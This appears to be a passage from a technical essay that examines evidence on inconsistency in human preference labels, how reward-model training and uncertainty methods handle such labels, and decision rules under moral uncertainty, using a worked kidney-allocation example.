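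A bigger problem is that similar prompts can ask different things. PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, and the 673 observations come from just seven pairs of similar prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that only three pairs made the same request in different words, and that in the other four, one prompt was more harmful. In one of those four, for example, one prompt asked what makes children under 12 trust a stranger online, and the other asked the same about teenagers. Li and colleagues had created their prompts by asking a language model for versions of the same request at different levels of harm, so the two prompts in some pairs may have been meant to receive different scores.

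The appendix counts 106 cases in which an annotator scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected. The headline figure of 240 inconsistent cases appears to include them. (The main text defines the categories differently, but that definition would imply far more than 240 large gaps.) Without the 106 cases, the inconsistent share falls from 35.7% to about 20%.

The three reworded pairs are better evidence. A person's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of these observations, and by more than 30 points in 17%. The prompts in one pair asked how to raise a nuclear reactor's power while defeating its safety systems, and one person scored them 100 and 0. On average, annotators scored one reactor prompt 15 points higher than the other, which suggests that its wording sounded more alarming. Two prompts about finding weaknesses in software had almost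 the same average score, but 22% of annotators scored them more than 30 points apart. Wording alone may not explain these gaps, because one prompt asked for "detailed steps" and the other specified that nobody would exploit the weaknesses.

The PRISM figure has a similar weakness. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, but the AI's responses were also identical in only 65. In the other 71, the annotator was scoring different responses and may have had good reason to prefer one.

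Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. This figure seems to come from a much larger set of about 44,000 pairs, which they use in the appendix to test other similarity thresholds. The rate in that set hardly changes as the prompts become more alike, and it is still 54% to 55% when they are identical. They present this as a sign that the result is robust, but it could equally mean that the gaps in ratings have little to do with the prompts. PRISM participants usually rated up to four models' responses to their opening message, so many of these pairs probably compare a good response with a bad one.

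### The 44 repeated ratings

The strongest evidence in the study comes from 44 cases in which one person gave different scores to the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. Ghafouri and colleagues classified each case by hand. The table shows the classifications by topic of the exchange.

| Content of the exchange | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artifact | Genuine but unsettled |
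|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings and thanks | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Facts | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Values | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 44 | 25 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

One annotator scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude because they can't think of a preference that would explain it. A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model received scores of 87 and 54, which they classify as a constructed preference because the reply could seem balanced or evasive. In a case they classify as an artifact, the AI merely repeated the user's words, and the annotator still gave it a high or middling score on one occasion.

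They see the close match between content and type as evidence that the four types are meaningful, but they used the content to assign the types. A coder who assumes that nobody has preferences about greetings will classify every inconsistent rating of a greeting as a non-attitude. The inconsistency could have other causes. For example, an ordinary greeting might look poor beside three warmer ones and excellent beside three failures.

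They looked only at identical exchanges whose scores differed by 15 points or more, and did not report how many identical exchanges received similar scores. So 57% is the share of non-attitudes among large contradictions, and they acknowledge that it doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. Requiring identical exchanges also favours small talk, because people often type "Hello" and get the same reply, but rarely ask the same moral question twice and get an identical answer.

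Some of the repeated ratings may have been made at the same time. After the first message in a PRISM conversation, Kirk and colleagues showed participants two responses from the same model side by side, and for a short message these could be identical. In one of the 44 cases, the annotator gave scores of 100 and 50 to a reply to a thank-you that mentions tips on investing money. This exchange seems unlikely to have recurred word for word in a later conversation. If the annotator saw both copies at once, they may have rated one and ignored the other. Kirk and colleagues also warn that their slider adds some noise to each person's ratings.

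### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the other half. Across annotators, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Because inconsistent annotators are more lenient, the researchers conclude that inconsistency isn't random error around a shared view.

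The figure of 18.6% is hard to reproduce from the appendix. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. The verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when they drew panels from the more consistent half of annotators instead of from everyone, and for 11 prompts when they drew from the less consistent half. The two numbers add up to 28, or 18.7% of the prompts, which may be where the figure comes from. If so, it combines the effect of removing inconsistent annotators with the effect of removing consistent ones. The appendix includes no comparison with removing half the annotators at random, which would probably also change some close verdicts.

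The measure of inconsistency in this part of the study is also questionable, because it doesn't involve repeated questions or even similar ones. The researchers grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or harm to children. For each annotator and theme, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of scores within the theme / expected variance in a random set of that annotator's scores.

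A low ratio means an annotator gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. But those prompts can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a careful annotator should often score them differently. Suppose two people each rate five prompts on one theme, in order of increasing harm, and five harmless prompts on other subjects.

| Annotator | Scores on the theme | Scores on harmless prompts | Inconsistency ratio |
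|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 85, 90, 95, 100, 100 | All 0 | 0.02 |
| Lenient | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | All 0 | 0.69 |

Neither annotator has contradicted themselves, and both put the prompts in a sensible order. The lenient annotator gets a much higher ratio because they use more of the scale, while the strict annotator's scores are clustered near the top.

Dividing by each annotator's overall variance is supposed to correct for differences in how people use the scale. It would help with someone who scores everything near 100, but not with the strict annotator, whose scores fall in a narrow range only on the harmful theme. The measure itself could therefore produce at least part of the link between consistency and harsher ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models. Doing so could make the models worse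 if the measure rates people as less consistent because they distinguish mild harms from severe ones.

The ratio varied over four times as much between themes as between annotators, and an annotator's age, education, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation. This also fits the explanation that the ratio mostly reflects how much the prompts on a theme differ in severity.

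### Moral doubt in the repeated ratings

Only four of the 44 repeated ratings were about values, which is far too few to compare the noise reading with the credence reading. Two scores from one person also can't establish a frequency. In the published examples with moral or political content, the raters didn't change sides. The reply about Kanye West got scores of 87 and 54, and someone gave an AI 63 and 85 for agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person. All four scores are in the upper half of the scale.

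These scores also measure what people thought of a response. Someone could be certain that Kanye West is a bad role model and still be unsure whether an AI should say so, which is a separate moral question.

Scores for harmfulness are closer to moral judgments, but a scale from 0 to 100 can hide moral doubt. A person who thinks a request is equally likely to be very harmful or harmless might consistently score it 50, just like a person who is certain that it is moderately harmful.

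Developers who screen out non-attitudes could also remove answers that reflect moral doubt. In the formal version of their framework, Ghafouri and colleagues assume that an annotator either prefers one of the two options or has no preference, and that a real preference produces the same answer almost every time. They say that an annotator whose repeated answers match only about half the time is probably producing non-attitudes. But someone who is 60% confident that patient A should get the kidney, and who answers by sampling from their beliefs, will give matching answers 52% of the time.

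Ghafouri and colleagues allow for real but unsettled attitudes, which they would identify from the content of the question. This works for a greeting, which people don't agonise over. It helps much less with the kidney question, where one person may have thought hard and remained torn while another has no opinion.

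## How reward models treat inconsistent labels

Developers who keep a person's inconsistent labels still have to choose how a reward model learns from them. Standard training turns a seven-to-three split into a small difference in score. Other methods treat the split as error and remove it, or output a spread of possible scores instead of a single score.

### From a small score gap to a firm choice

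A Bradley–Terry reward model that learns only from seven A labels and three B labels gives A a score about 0.85 higher than B's. Training finds this gap, *g*, by minimising

−7 log σ(*g*) − 3 log σ(−*g*).

Here σ(*g*) is the predicted probability of an A label, which is 0.7 at the minimum. The reward model still contains the split at this point, because anyone who knows the gap can calculate 0.7 from it.

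The split disappears when a system acts on the scores. A system that picks the highest-scoring option gives the kidney to A every time, and would do the same if the gap were 0.01 or 10. In practice, developers also penalise a language model for moving away from its original behaviour. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) starts from the standard formula, in which the best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty.

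If the language model was originally as likely to choose A as B, then with β = 1 it chooses A 70% of the time, which seems to reproduce the person's split. With β = 0.5 it chooses A 84% of the time, and with β = 0.1 about 99.98% of the time. How much of the split the model preserves depends on the developers' penalty, which they don't base on how torn the person is.

Most annotators label a pair only once, which loses information even earlier. Hahami and colleagues point out that someone who is 51% inclined towards an answer and someone who is 99% inclined towards it can give the same label. They recommend training methods that preserve an annotator's confidence, which requires asking annotators how confident they are.

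### Correcting for a fixed error rate

A developer who accepts the noise reading will want to undo the errors. Let *q* be the share of A labels that the person would give without errors, and suppose an error reverses each label with probability *e*. The recorded share *p* consists of correct A labels and reversed B labels:

*p* = *q*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *q*)*e*.

Solving for *q* gives the correction

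*q* = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*).

The table applies it to a recorded share of 0.7.

| Assumed error rate | Corrected share for A | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 1.61 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | Infinite |

With an assumed error rate of 0.3, the calculation is (0.7 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.6) = 1, so the corrected data describe someone who would always choose A. If the person had been 70% convinced that A should get the kidney, and chose A 70% of the time as a result, the correction would have erased all of their doubt. No one could detect this mistake from the labels alone because, as with Ana and Ben, both explanations predict the same labels.

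Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, built this correction into direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. For each comparison, they replace the ordinary loss with

[(1 − *e*) × loss for the recorded label − *e* × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2*e*).

On average, this equals the loss that error-free labels would have produced. The flip rate *e* is the chance that an error reverses one label, not the chance that two answers differ. For the kidney labels with *e* = 0.3, the terms favouring B cancel exactly, and training increases the gap without limit.

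An older method, conservative DPO, adds the loss for the opposite label instead of subtracting it. With the same assumed error rate, the model would then predict A labels 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The two methods are designed for the same kind of noise, but they move the person's 70% in opposite directions.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested their method by training a small language model, GPT-2 large, to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true scores. They kept only pairs of reviews whose scores clearly differed, then reversed 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 training steps, ordinary DPO averaged 0.88 and conservative DPO averaged 0.83. The corrected version averaged 0.99, which was as good as training on clean labels. Applying the correction to a separate reward model also raised the final score from 0.78 to 0.94.

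These are good results for labels that really are corrupted. But the researchers removed the close calls and created every error themselves, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a real person's reversals are errors. They also tested the method without artificial errors, on a public dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. With an assumed error rate of 0.1, the corrected method improved a larger model's win rate by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO. Some labels in that dataset are probably wrong, so a mild correction may well help even if other reversals reflect doubt.

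The method needs a value for *e*. Chowdhury and colleagues assume it is known in their theory and tune it by cross-validation in practice. If errors affect every question equally, they can't be more common than reversals on easy questions, where people almost always agree with themselves. In the kidney experiment by Boerstler and colleagues, response stability on one easy pair was 99.0%, so a constant error rate could be at most about 1%. Correcting for a 1% error rate changes a 70% share to 70.4%. Error could therefore explain the seven-to-three split only if errors were much more common on hard questions.

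### Error rates that depend on the item

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) make that claim about AI training data in *When Human Preferences Flip*. Their method, flipping-aware DPO, assumes that an annotator first produces a label according to a Bradley–Terry model and that something may then reverse it, with a probability that differs from pair to pair. They attribute the noise mostly to external causes, such as distraction or someone deliberately altering the labels, rather than to the annotator's judgment.

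The method estimates the probability that a label is reversed from the lengths of the two responses, how improbable their wording is under the language model, and the gap between the model's implicit scores for them. Training alternates between estimating these probabilities and improving the language model. The method ignores a pair's label if the estimated probability is 0.5, and trains towards the opposite answer if it is higher.

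In the main experiments, the researchers dropped pairs with similar quality scores, then reversed up to 40% of the remaining labels, using a formula based on features of the responses to choose which ones. With 40% reversed, a small model trained with ordinary DPO identified the better response in 52% of clean test pairs on one dataset, barely better than chance. Flipping-aware DPO reached 71%, and the best competing method reached 54%. On an easier dataset, flipping-aware DPO reached 99% and ordinary DPO 59%.

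The method does so well partly because the artificial reversals follow a pattern it can learn, although the researchers made this harder by letting it use only the response lengths. When no reversals were added to the first dataset, its accuracy was 73%, compared with 68% for ordinary DPO, and both trained models won about 67% of comparisons with the model they started from. Its advantage was therefore smaller with real labels, and it appeared in predicting preferences but not in writing better responses.

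A separate error rate for every pair also makes the kidney problem worse, because each pair has two unknowns, *q* and *e*, and only one observed share. A share of 0.7 fits *q* = 0.7 with no errors, *q* = 0.9 with 25% errors and *q* = 1 with 30% errors. The model has to use the features of the responses to distinguish between these explanations.

Xu and colleagues prove that their method would recover the clean preferences if it had the right error rates, and that the estimated error rates converge to the right values if the preference model is already accurate. Neither result shows that the method can learn both the preferences and the error rates from the labels alone. Using the score difference to predict errors is also risky, because people change their answers most often when the options are close. A model that learns this pattern can classify close calls as corrupted and ignore them,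 though in moral questions those may be the cases where a person's doubt matters most.

### Distributional Preference Learning

A distributional reward model keeps the variation instead of correcting it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's answer but isn't in the reward model's input. This can include the annotator's identity, the instructions they received, the day or a random error of judgment. Ben's changing standpoint and the noise in Ana's answers are both hidden context.

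"Distributional Preference Learning" proves that when labels depend on hidden context (factors missing from the data), standard Bradley–Terry training ranks options by Borda count, assuming the data cover all pairs equally. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating the others. The learned score can therefore rank A below B even if the person chooses A over B 70% of the time.

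Suppose Ben judges two more patients. C has waited two years and would gain eighteen years of life, and D has waited one year and would gain fifteen. 70% of the time, Ben cares most about waiting and ranks the patients A, B, C, D. The other 30% of the time, he cares most about years of life and ranks them B, C, D, A.

| Patient | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Beats D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
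| A | – | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.30 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

A reward model trained on all the pairs would score B above A, but only because B always beats two other patients, whom nobody proposes to choose over B. If the data contained only the comparisons between A and B, the model would score A higher.

Borda count also ignores how much better one option is than another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes. Most users prefer not to hear about a grant for poorer students, so training lowers the score of that information, even though it enormously helps the few who need it. They prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. This is also why Ben's answers can't show which patient he favours on average. Standard training does recover the average-utility ranking when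 hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every option.

Distributional Preference Learning gives each option a distribution of scores. One version outputs the mean μ and standard deviation *s* of a normal distribution, and predicts that A beats B with probability

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(*s*_A² + *s*_B²)).

The other version outputs a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores, so it can represent two separate peaks. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses a more flexible method and reports that it tends to produce several peaks where annotators disagree strongly, based on a dataset that records those disagreements.

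For one pair of patients, the normal version has the same problem as a random utility model, because the share of A answers isn't enough to separate the gap between the means from the widths of the distributions. Comparisons with other patients can help determine the widths. But the formula also treats A's and B's scores as independent draws, so it leaves out the correlation that would identify Ben, who scores A highly exactly when he scores B poorly.

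In the main experiment, the hidden context was the annotators' instructions. Annotators picked the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but the reward models were trained without labels showing which was which. The researchers then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot. The table shows how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one, and how often its rankings matched people's judgments of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

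| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Separate probabilities, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Separate probabilities, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Outputting a distribution improved the models only when the researchers also scored each answer by the low end of its distribution. This penalises answers that one set of instructions favours and the other opposes.

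Siththaranjan and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in scores the visible text explains. In the normal-distribution version, it explained 89% with only the helpfulness comparisons, 77% with only the harmlessness comparisons and 53% with both. The drop when the two are combined is good evidence that the method detects conflicting instructions. However, the version with separate probabilities gave 63%, 53% and 41% for the same data, so the figures are useful for comparing datasets but don't measure how torn people are.

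### Quantiles and conformal intervals

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on numerical ratings instead of comparisons. The model outputs quantiles, such as the score that 90% of ratings should fall below. It learns that quantile because training penalises guesses that are too low nine times as heavily as guesses that are too high. The median serves as the ordinary score.

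The researchers then use conformal prediction, a method for checking how wide an interval needs to be. They hold out a fifth of the training examples and, for each one, count how many neighbouring quantile bands it takes to cover the actual rating, using the narrowest group of each size. They choose the number that covers 90% of the held-out ratings and use it for new responses. If the new responses resemble the held-out ones, the intervals will contain at least 90% of ratings on average.

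The method is also meant to achieve 90% coverage on each individual response, but the proof of this relies on ratings having a single peak, which is doubtful for a divided person. Suppose someone rates an answer 9 out of 10 on seven occasions and 2 on the other three. A 90% interval has to include both numbers, so it would be about as wide as the interval for someone whose ratings were spread evenly between 2 and 9.

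Pan and colleagues tested whether narrow intervals identify reliable scores. On the half of responses with the narrowest intervals, the model explained 54% of the variation in ratings in a helpfulness dataset, 79% in an overall quality dataset and 98.5% in a harm severity dataset. A model without uncertainty estimates, tested on random halves, explained 36%, 56% and 85%. The best competing methods were much closer, at 53%, 77% and 95.5%.

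The next stage of the method treats the width of an interval as measurement noise and gives responses with wide intervals less influence when training a language model. (For a normal distribution, the formula gives twice the correct standard deviation for the noise, because it divides the full width of the interval, rather than half of it, by 1.645.) A lasting disagreement about values would also widen the interval, and the method would treat it as noise too. The reported experiments test only the predicted ratings. Pan and colleagues leave broader tests of language models trained this way to future work.

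### Ignorance from limited data

Many other uncertainty methods measure something different, which is how little the reward model knows. *RewardUQ* compares four of them:

- An ensemble of small scoring networks trained on top of one language model. If their scores differ, the reward model is unsure.
- An ensemble that gives each member its own small adjustments throughout the language model.
- Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one model and measures how much the score changes.
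- A Bayesian method, which calculates the range of weights in a final scoring layer that fit the data.

The researchers trained these on three datasets, the largest with about 273,000 comparisons, and evaluated them on a fourth. They ranked the methods by a measure that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes. The Bayesian method did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on one dataset. The choice of language model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that kept the language model fixed did much better when it had already been trained to score responses. The study did not test whether any of the methods improves a language model trained on the scores.

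Collecting more kidney labels would make the reward model surer of the gap, but it would not make the person any less torn.

The Bayesian method separates the two kinds of uncertainty even more sharply. To save computation, *RewardUQ* uses a version in which the uncertainty depends on which pairs annotators compared, not on which options they chose. A person who answered A ten times and a person who split seven to three would therefore produce different scores but the same uncertainty.

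The table shows what would happen to each method's spread if the developers collected unlimited labels from people who stayed as divided as before.

| Method | What the spread represents | With unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|
| Siththaranjan and colleagues | Any hidden context, including differences between people and noise | It remains |
| Pan and colleagues | Variation in ratings, plus errors in the model's predictions | The variation in ratings remains |
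| Methods in *RewardUQ* | The model's ignorance | It shrinks towards zero |

Hahami and colleagues show how a developer could use any of these distributions in training. They treat the score *r* as random and replace it with a single cautious score,

−β log E[e^(−*r*/β)],

where E is the average over the distribution. For a normal distribution, this is the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. When β is very large, the result is the plain average, and when β is very small, it is the lowest score in the distribution, so the formula includes two common ways of combining an ensemble. A related argument reverses the signs and raises the score of uncertain answers. The mathematics doesn't determine whether uncertainty should count against an answer.

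Distributional Preference Learning also doesn't distinguish between sources of uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues say that the variance is useful only if it reflects the model's epistemic uncertainty, and they suggest estimating it with an ensemble or a Bayesian final layer. If a developer used Distributional Preference Learning instead, a person's own doubt would lower the score just as a shortage of data would.

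A model can report its own ignorance separately from variation in human ratings. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), disagreement within an ensemble measures the first, and the spread among several human ratings of the same action measures the second. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tested this kind of separation on dice whose true randomness was known. A language model predicted how 500 unfair three-sided dice would land, and a statistical model combined the predictions with up to ten actual rolls. As the rolls accumulated, estimated ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the estimated randomness of the dice stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true value of 0.892.

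### Variation between people and within one person

Human labels have a complication that dice don't. When several ratings of one item differ, the people may disagree with each other, or each of them may be inconsistent. Let person *i* choose A with probability *q_i*, and record an A label as 1 and a B label as 0. The variance of a label from a random person then has two parts:

variance of a label = variance of *q_i* across people + average of *q_i*(1 − *q_i*).

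The first part is disagreement between people, and the second is variation in each person's own answers. A person's flip rate is 2q_i(1 − q_i), so the second part is half the average flip rate.

The variance of a label that can only be 0 or 1 depends on nothing but the share of A labels. If that share is 0.7, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, whatever the people are like:

| Population | Between people | Within people | Average flip rate |
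|---|---|---|---|
| 70% always choose A, 30% always choose B | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% choose A with probability 0.9, 40% with probability 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Everyone chooses A with probability 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

If each person labels the pair once, all three populations produce independent labels, each with a 70% chance of being A. Labels from more people would not help tell the populations apart, because any given dataset is equally likely under all three. *RAR^2* (2026) applies the same equation to an AI judge that may score the same response differently each time, and notes that a single verdict per response reveals only the total.

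A developer could try to get around this problem by assuming that people behave similarly on similar questions. If a model of someone's other answers predicts A with near certainty, a B label looks like a slip. But that conclusion depends on the model, and the person might have a stable view about this pair that the model doesn't capture. Only asking about the pair again would show it.

Lail recognises that one label per person can't separate variation between people from variation within a person, but argues that there is no need to. That is right for Lail's purpose of deciding where more expert labels would reduce a judge's ignorance, since more labels remove neither kind of variation. But a system that acts for one person does need to separate them, because the person may be certain if the variation is entirely between people, while variation within the person may give the system a reason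 to hedge.

Asking each person the same question repeatedly makes it possible to estimate how much of the variance in answers comes from variation within people. In the kidney data of Boerstler and colleagues, the average flip rate on the pair that split participants almost evenly was between about 14% and 24%, so variation within people accounts for roughly 27% to 47% of the total variance. With only one answer per person, the data would have been compatible with any share from 0% to 100%.

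Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest dividing the variance in labels into an "artifact" part, estimated from people's inconsistency, and a "preference" part, estimated from cases where people are consistent but disagree with each other. This uses repeated answers in the right way, but calling the first part "artifact" assumes that inconsistency doesn't reflect moral uncertainty. A person who is torn about the kidney would add only to the artifact part.

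### Separating occasions from momentary noise

If people answer the same question more than once per session, researchers can further split the variation within one person into changes within a session, like Ana's, and changes between sessions, like Ben's.

Three rates of disagreement are enough to estimate the parts:

- momentary part = half the flip rate within a session;
- occasion part = half the difference between the flip rate across sessions and the flip rate within a session;
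- person part = half the difference between the rate at which two people disagree and the flip rate across sessions.

Suppose people contradict themselves 10% of the time within a session and 24% of the time across sessions, and two different people disagree 50% of the time. The total variance of 0.25 then splits into a momentary part of 0.05, an occasion part of 0.07 and a person part of 0.13.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) develop a similar framework for training data in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, with separate terms for item difficulty, lasting differences between annotators, and circumstances specific to one occasion. They applied it to 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from the other and explained why. Two months later, they judged whether everyone's labels and explanations made sense, without knowing whose they were.

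On items the researchers classified as ambiguous, the odds that a label differed from the consensus were nine times as high as on other items. But annotators were somewhat less likely to reject their own earlier labels on the ambiguous items. This suggests that people can disagree with each other about an ambiguous case while each holds a stable view of it. The evidence is limited because the study had only four annotators and the researchers used the annotations themselves to identify ambiguous items.

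The study doesn't really measure how often people changed their labels. In the second round, annotators evaluated existing explanations instead of labelling the sentences again, and someone reading a good explanation may accept an answer they wouldn't have given. Chew and colleagues report a small variance for the two rounds (0.05, compared with 0.55 for items), but this also seems to measure whether annotators as a group departed from the consensus more often in one round than the other. If half the annotators had changed in one direction and half in the other, the variance could have been zero.

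### Labels that would separate the sources

Estimating every part would require the same people to judge the same items at least twice in each of several sessions. Chew and colleagues similarly recommend more annotators, repeated judgments and designs in which every annotator sees every item. The sessions should be far enough apart for people to forget their answers. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), one expert divided and labelled ancient myths three times, with gaps of five weeks to ten months.

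Memory is a bigger problem within a session, where it makes the flip rate too low and the occasion part too large. Changing the order of the options and placing other questions between repeats, as the kidney studies did, would help. The confidence ratings that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong recommend would add information that the variances can't provide.

Measuring inconsistency across a group takes fairly little repetition. If 200 people each judge a pair twice and 30% change their answer, the estimated flip rate is accurate to about six percentage points either way. Measuring one person's inconsistency is much harder, since ten answers to one question give only a rough estimate of how often they would choose each option. A reward model would have to combine a person's answers to many similar questions, and would need some repeated questions to check its predictions about that person's inconsistency.

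The statistical model that Lail uses for groups could then represent one person. It stores a distribution over the person's probability of answering A, instead of a single estimate. If every probability is equally likely at the start, the variance due to uncertainty about that probability is 0.017 after seven A answers and three B answers, and 0.0002 after 700 A answers and 300 B answers. The variance due to the person's own variation stays at about 0.21.

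## Choosing an action when the person's moral view is uncertain

Developers who preserve a person's seven-to-three split still have to turn it into a decision, because only one patient can have the kidney. The right choice may depend on how much is at stake as well as on how often the person gives each answer.

### A choice with unequal stakes

Suppose the person is drawn to two moral views. One counts only waiting time and favours A, while the other counts only years of life gained and favours B. If the waiting-time view is right, choosing A is better by 1 unit of choiceworthiness. If the years-of-life view is right, choosing B is better by 5 units. The person answers A 70% of the time.

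On the noise reading, an AI acting for this person should choose A. On the credence reading, they have a credence of 0.7 in the waiting-time view and 0.3 in the other, and the AI can compare the patients' expected choiceworthiness:

- A: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7
- B: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 = 1.5

It should choose B, even though the person rejected it in seven of ten answers. At these stakes, B is the better choice whenever the credence in the waiting-time view is below five sixths (about 0.83).

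In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend maximising expected choiceworthiness when the stakes on different views are comparable. They argue that people should treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. Their example is a woman who is certain that eating a person is wrong but unsure whether chickens are persons. Her doubt might be about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person, and she may not know which. It would be strange if she had to find out before deciding whether to eat chicken.

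MacAskill and colleagues argue that a person can assign probabilities to moral claims even if moral truths, unlike the weather, are not matters of chance. The thousandth digit of π isn't a matter of chance either, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still be willing to pay up to ten cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is 7.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Weatherson, Harman and Hedden hold that what a person ought to do depends on which moral principles are true, not on the person's doubts about them. If they are right, the probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 shouldn't affect who gets the kidney. But an AI's developers would find this advice hard to follow, because they don't know which principles are true.

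### An option that neither view ranks first

Patient C is a compromise option who has waited four and a half years and would gain eighteen years of life. In the table, each view's verdict is proportional to waiting time or to years gained.

| Option | Years waited | Years gained | Value on the waiting-time view | Value on the years-of-life view | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
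| B | 3 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 1.50 |
| C | 4.5 | 18 | 0.75 | 4 | 1.73 |

C wins, although it ranks second under each view. The rule doesn't favor compromises as such. An option worth a fraction *f* of the top choice under each view has an expected value of 2.2*f*, so it beats B only if *f* is more than about 0.68. A patient exactly halfway between A and B would score 1.1, the same as tossing a coin between them and worse than choosing B.

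The same pattern occurs under factual uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Frank Jackson's example of a doctor with three drugs for a skin complaint. One drug would relieve the complaint. Of the other two, one would cure it completely and one would kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which. The doctor should prescribe the first drug, even though it is certain not to be the best one.

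An AI can't determine that C is the best choice from answers about A and B alone, because even knowing the 70% figure exactly wouldn't tell it how good C is according to each view.

### Following the likeliest view

A simpler rule, known as "My Favorite Theory", is to act on whichever view the person finds most credible. This rule selects A whatever the stakes, but the result depends on how one counts views. Suppose the person's 0.7 credence in the waiting-time view is split among three versions of it, at 0.24, 0.23 and 0.23, which differ only over whether time on dialysis should count double. All three favour A, but the years-of-life view, at 0.3, is now the most credible single view, so the rule selects B even though the person is no more sympathetic to B than before.

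MacAskill and colleagues think this problem is reason enough to reject the rule. Johan Gustafsson, who had defended a version of it with Olle Torpman, later gave it up for a different reason. The rule can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation than another available series on every view the person takes seriously, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

Choosing the option most likely to be right avoids the counting problem. The probabilities of the three versions of the waiting-time view then add up to 0.7, so A is selected again. But this rule still doesn't account for the stakes, so it would select A even if B were 5,000 units better on the other view. Neither rule can select C, which has no chance of being the best option.

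### Votes and parliaments

Some moral views rank options without saying how much better one is than another, so their rankings can't be averaged directly. William MacAskill proposed Borda voting for such views. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023) describes a version in which each view gives an option one point for every option ranked below it and subtracts one for every option ranked above it. The person's credence in each view then weights that view's points.

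The waiting-time view ranks the patients A, C, B, and the years-of-life view ranks them B, C, A. A therefore scores 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8, while C scores 0 and B scores −0.8. C does almost as well as the top patient on both views, but this doesn't affect C's score, because each view still ranks one patient above C and one below. The number of options does affect the scores, which is why adding two other patients put B ahead of A in the earlier Borda count.

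Nick Bostrom suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. Here, the waiting-time view would have 70 delegates and the years-of-life view 30. A simple majority vote would choose A every time. If the delegates could bargain over many decisions, the 30 could concede questions they care little about in exchange for votes on this one. The parliament's decisions would then reflect the stakes without anyone having to measure them on a common scale, but only if there were other decisions to trade.

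*Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* (2023) describes a simulated parliament of 100 delegates who do not bargain. Its data came from 51,122 people who answered all 13 dilemmas in the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. The researchers defined six principles, such as saving the most human lives or protecting pedestrians who are crossing legally. They based each person's credence in a principle on the share of that person's choices that fit it.

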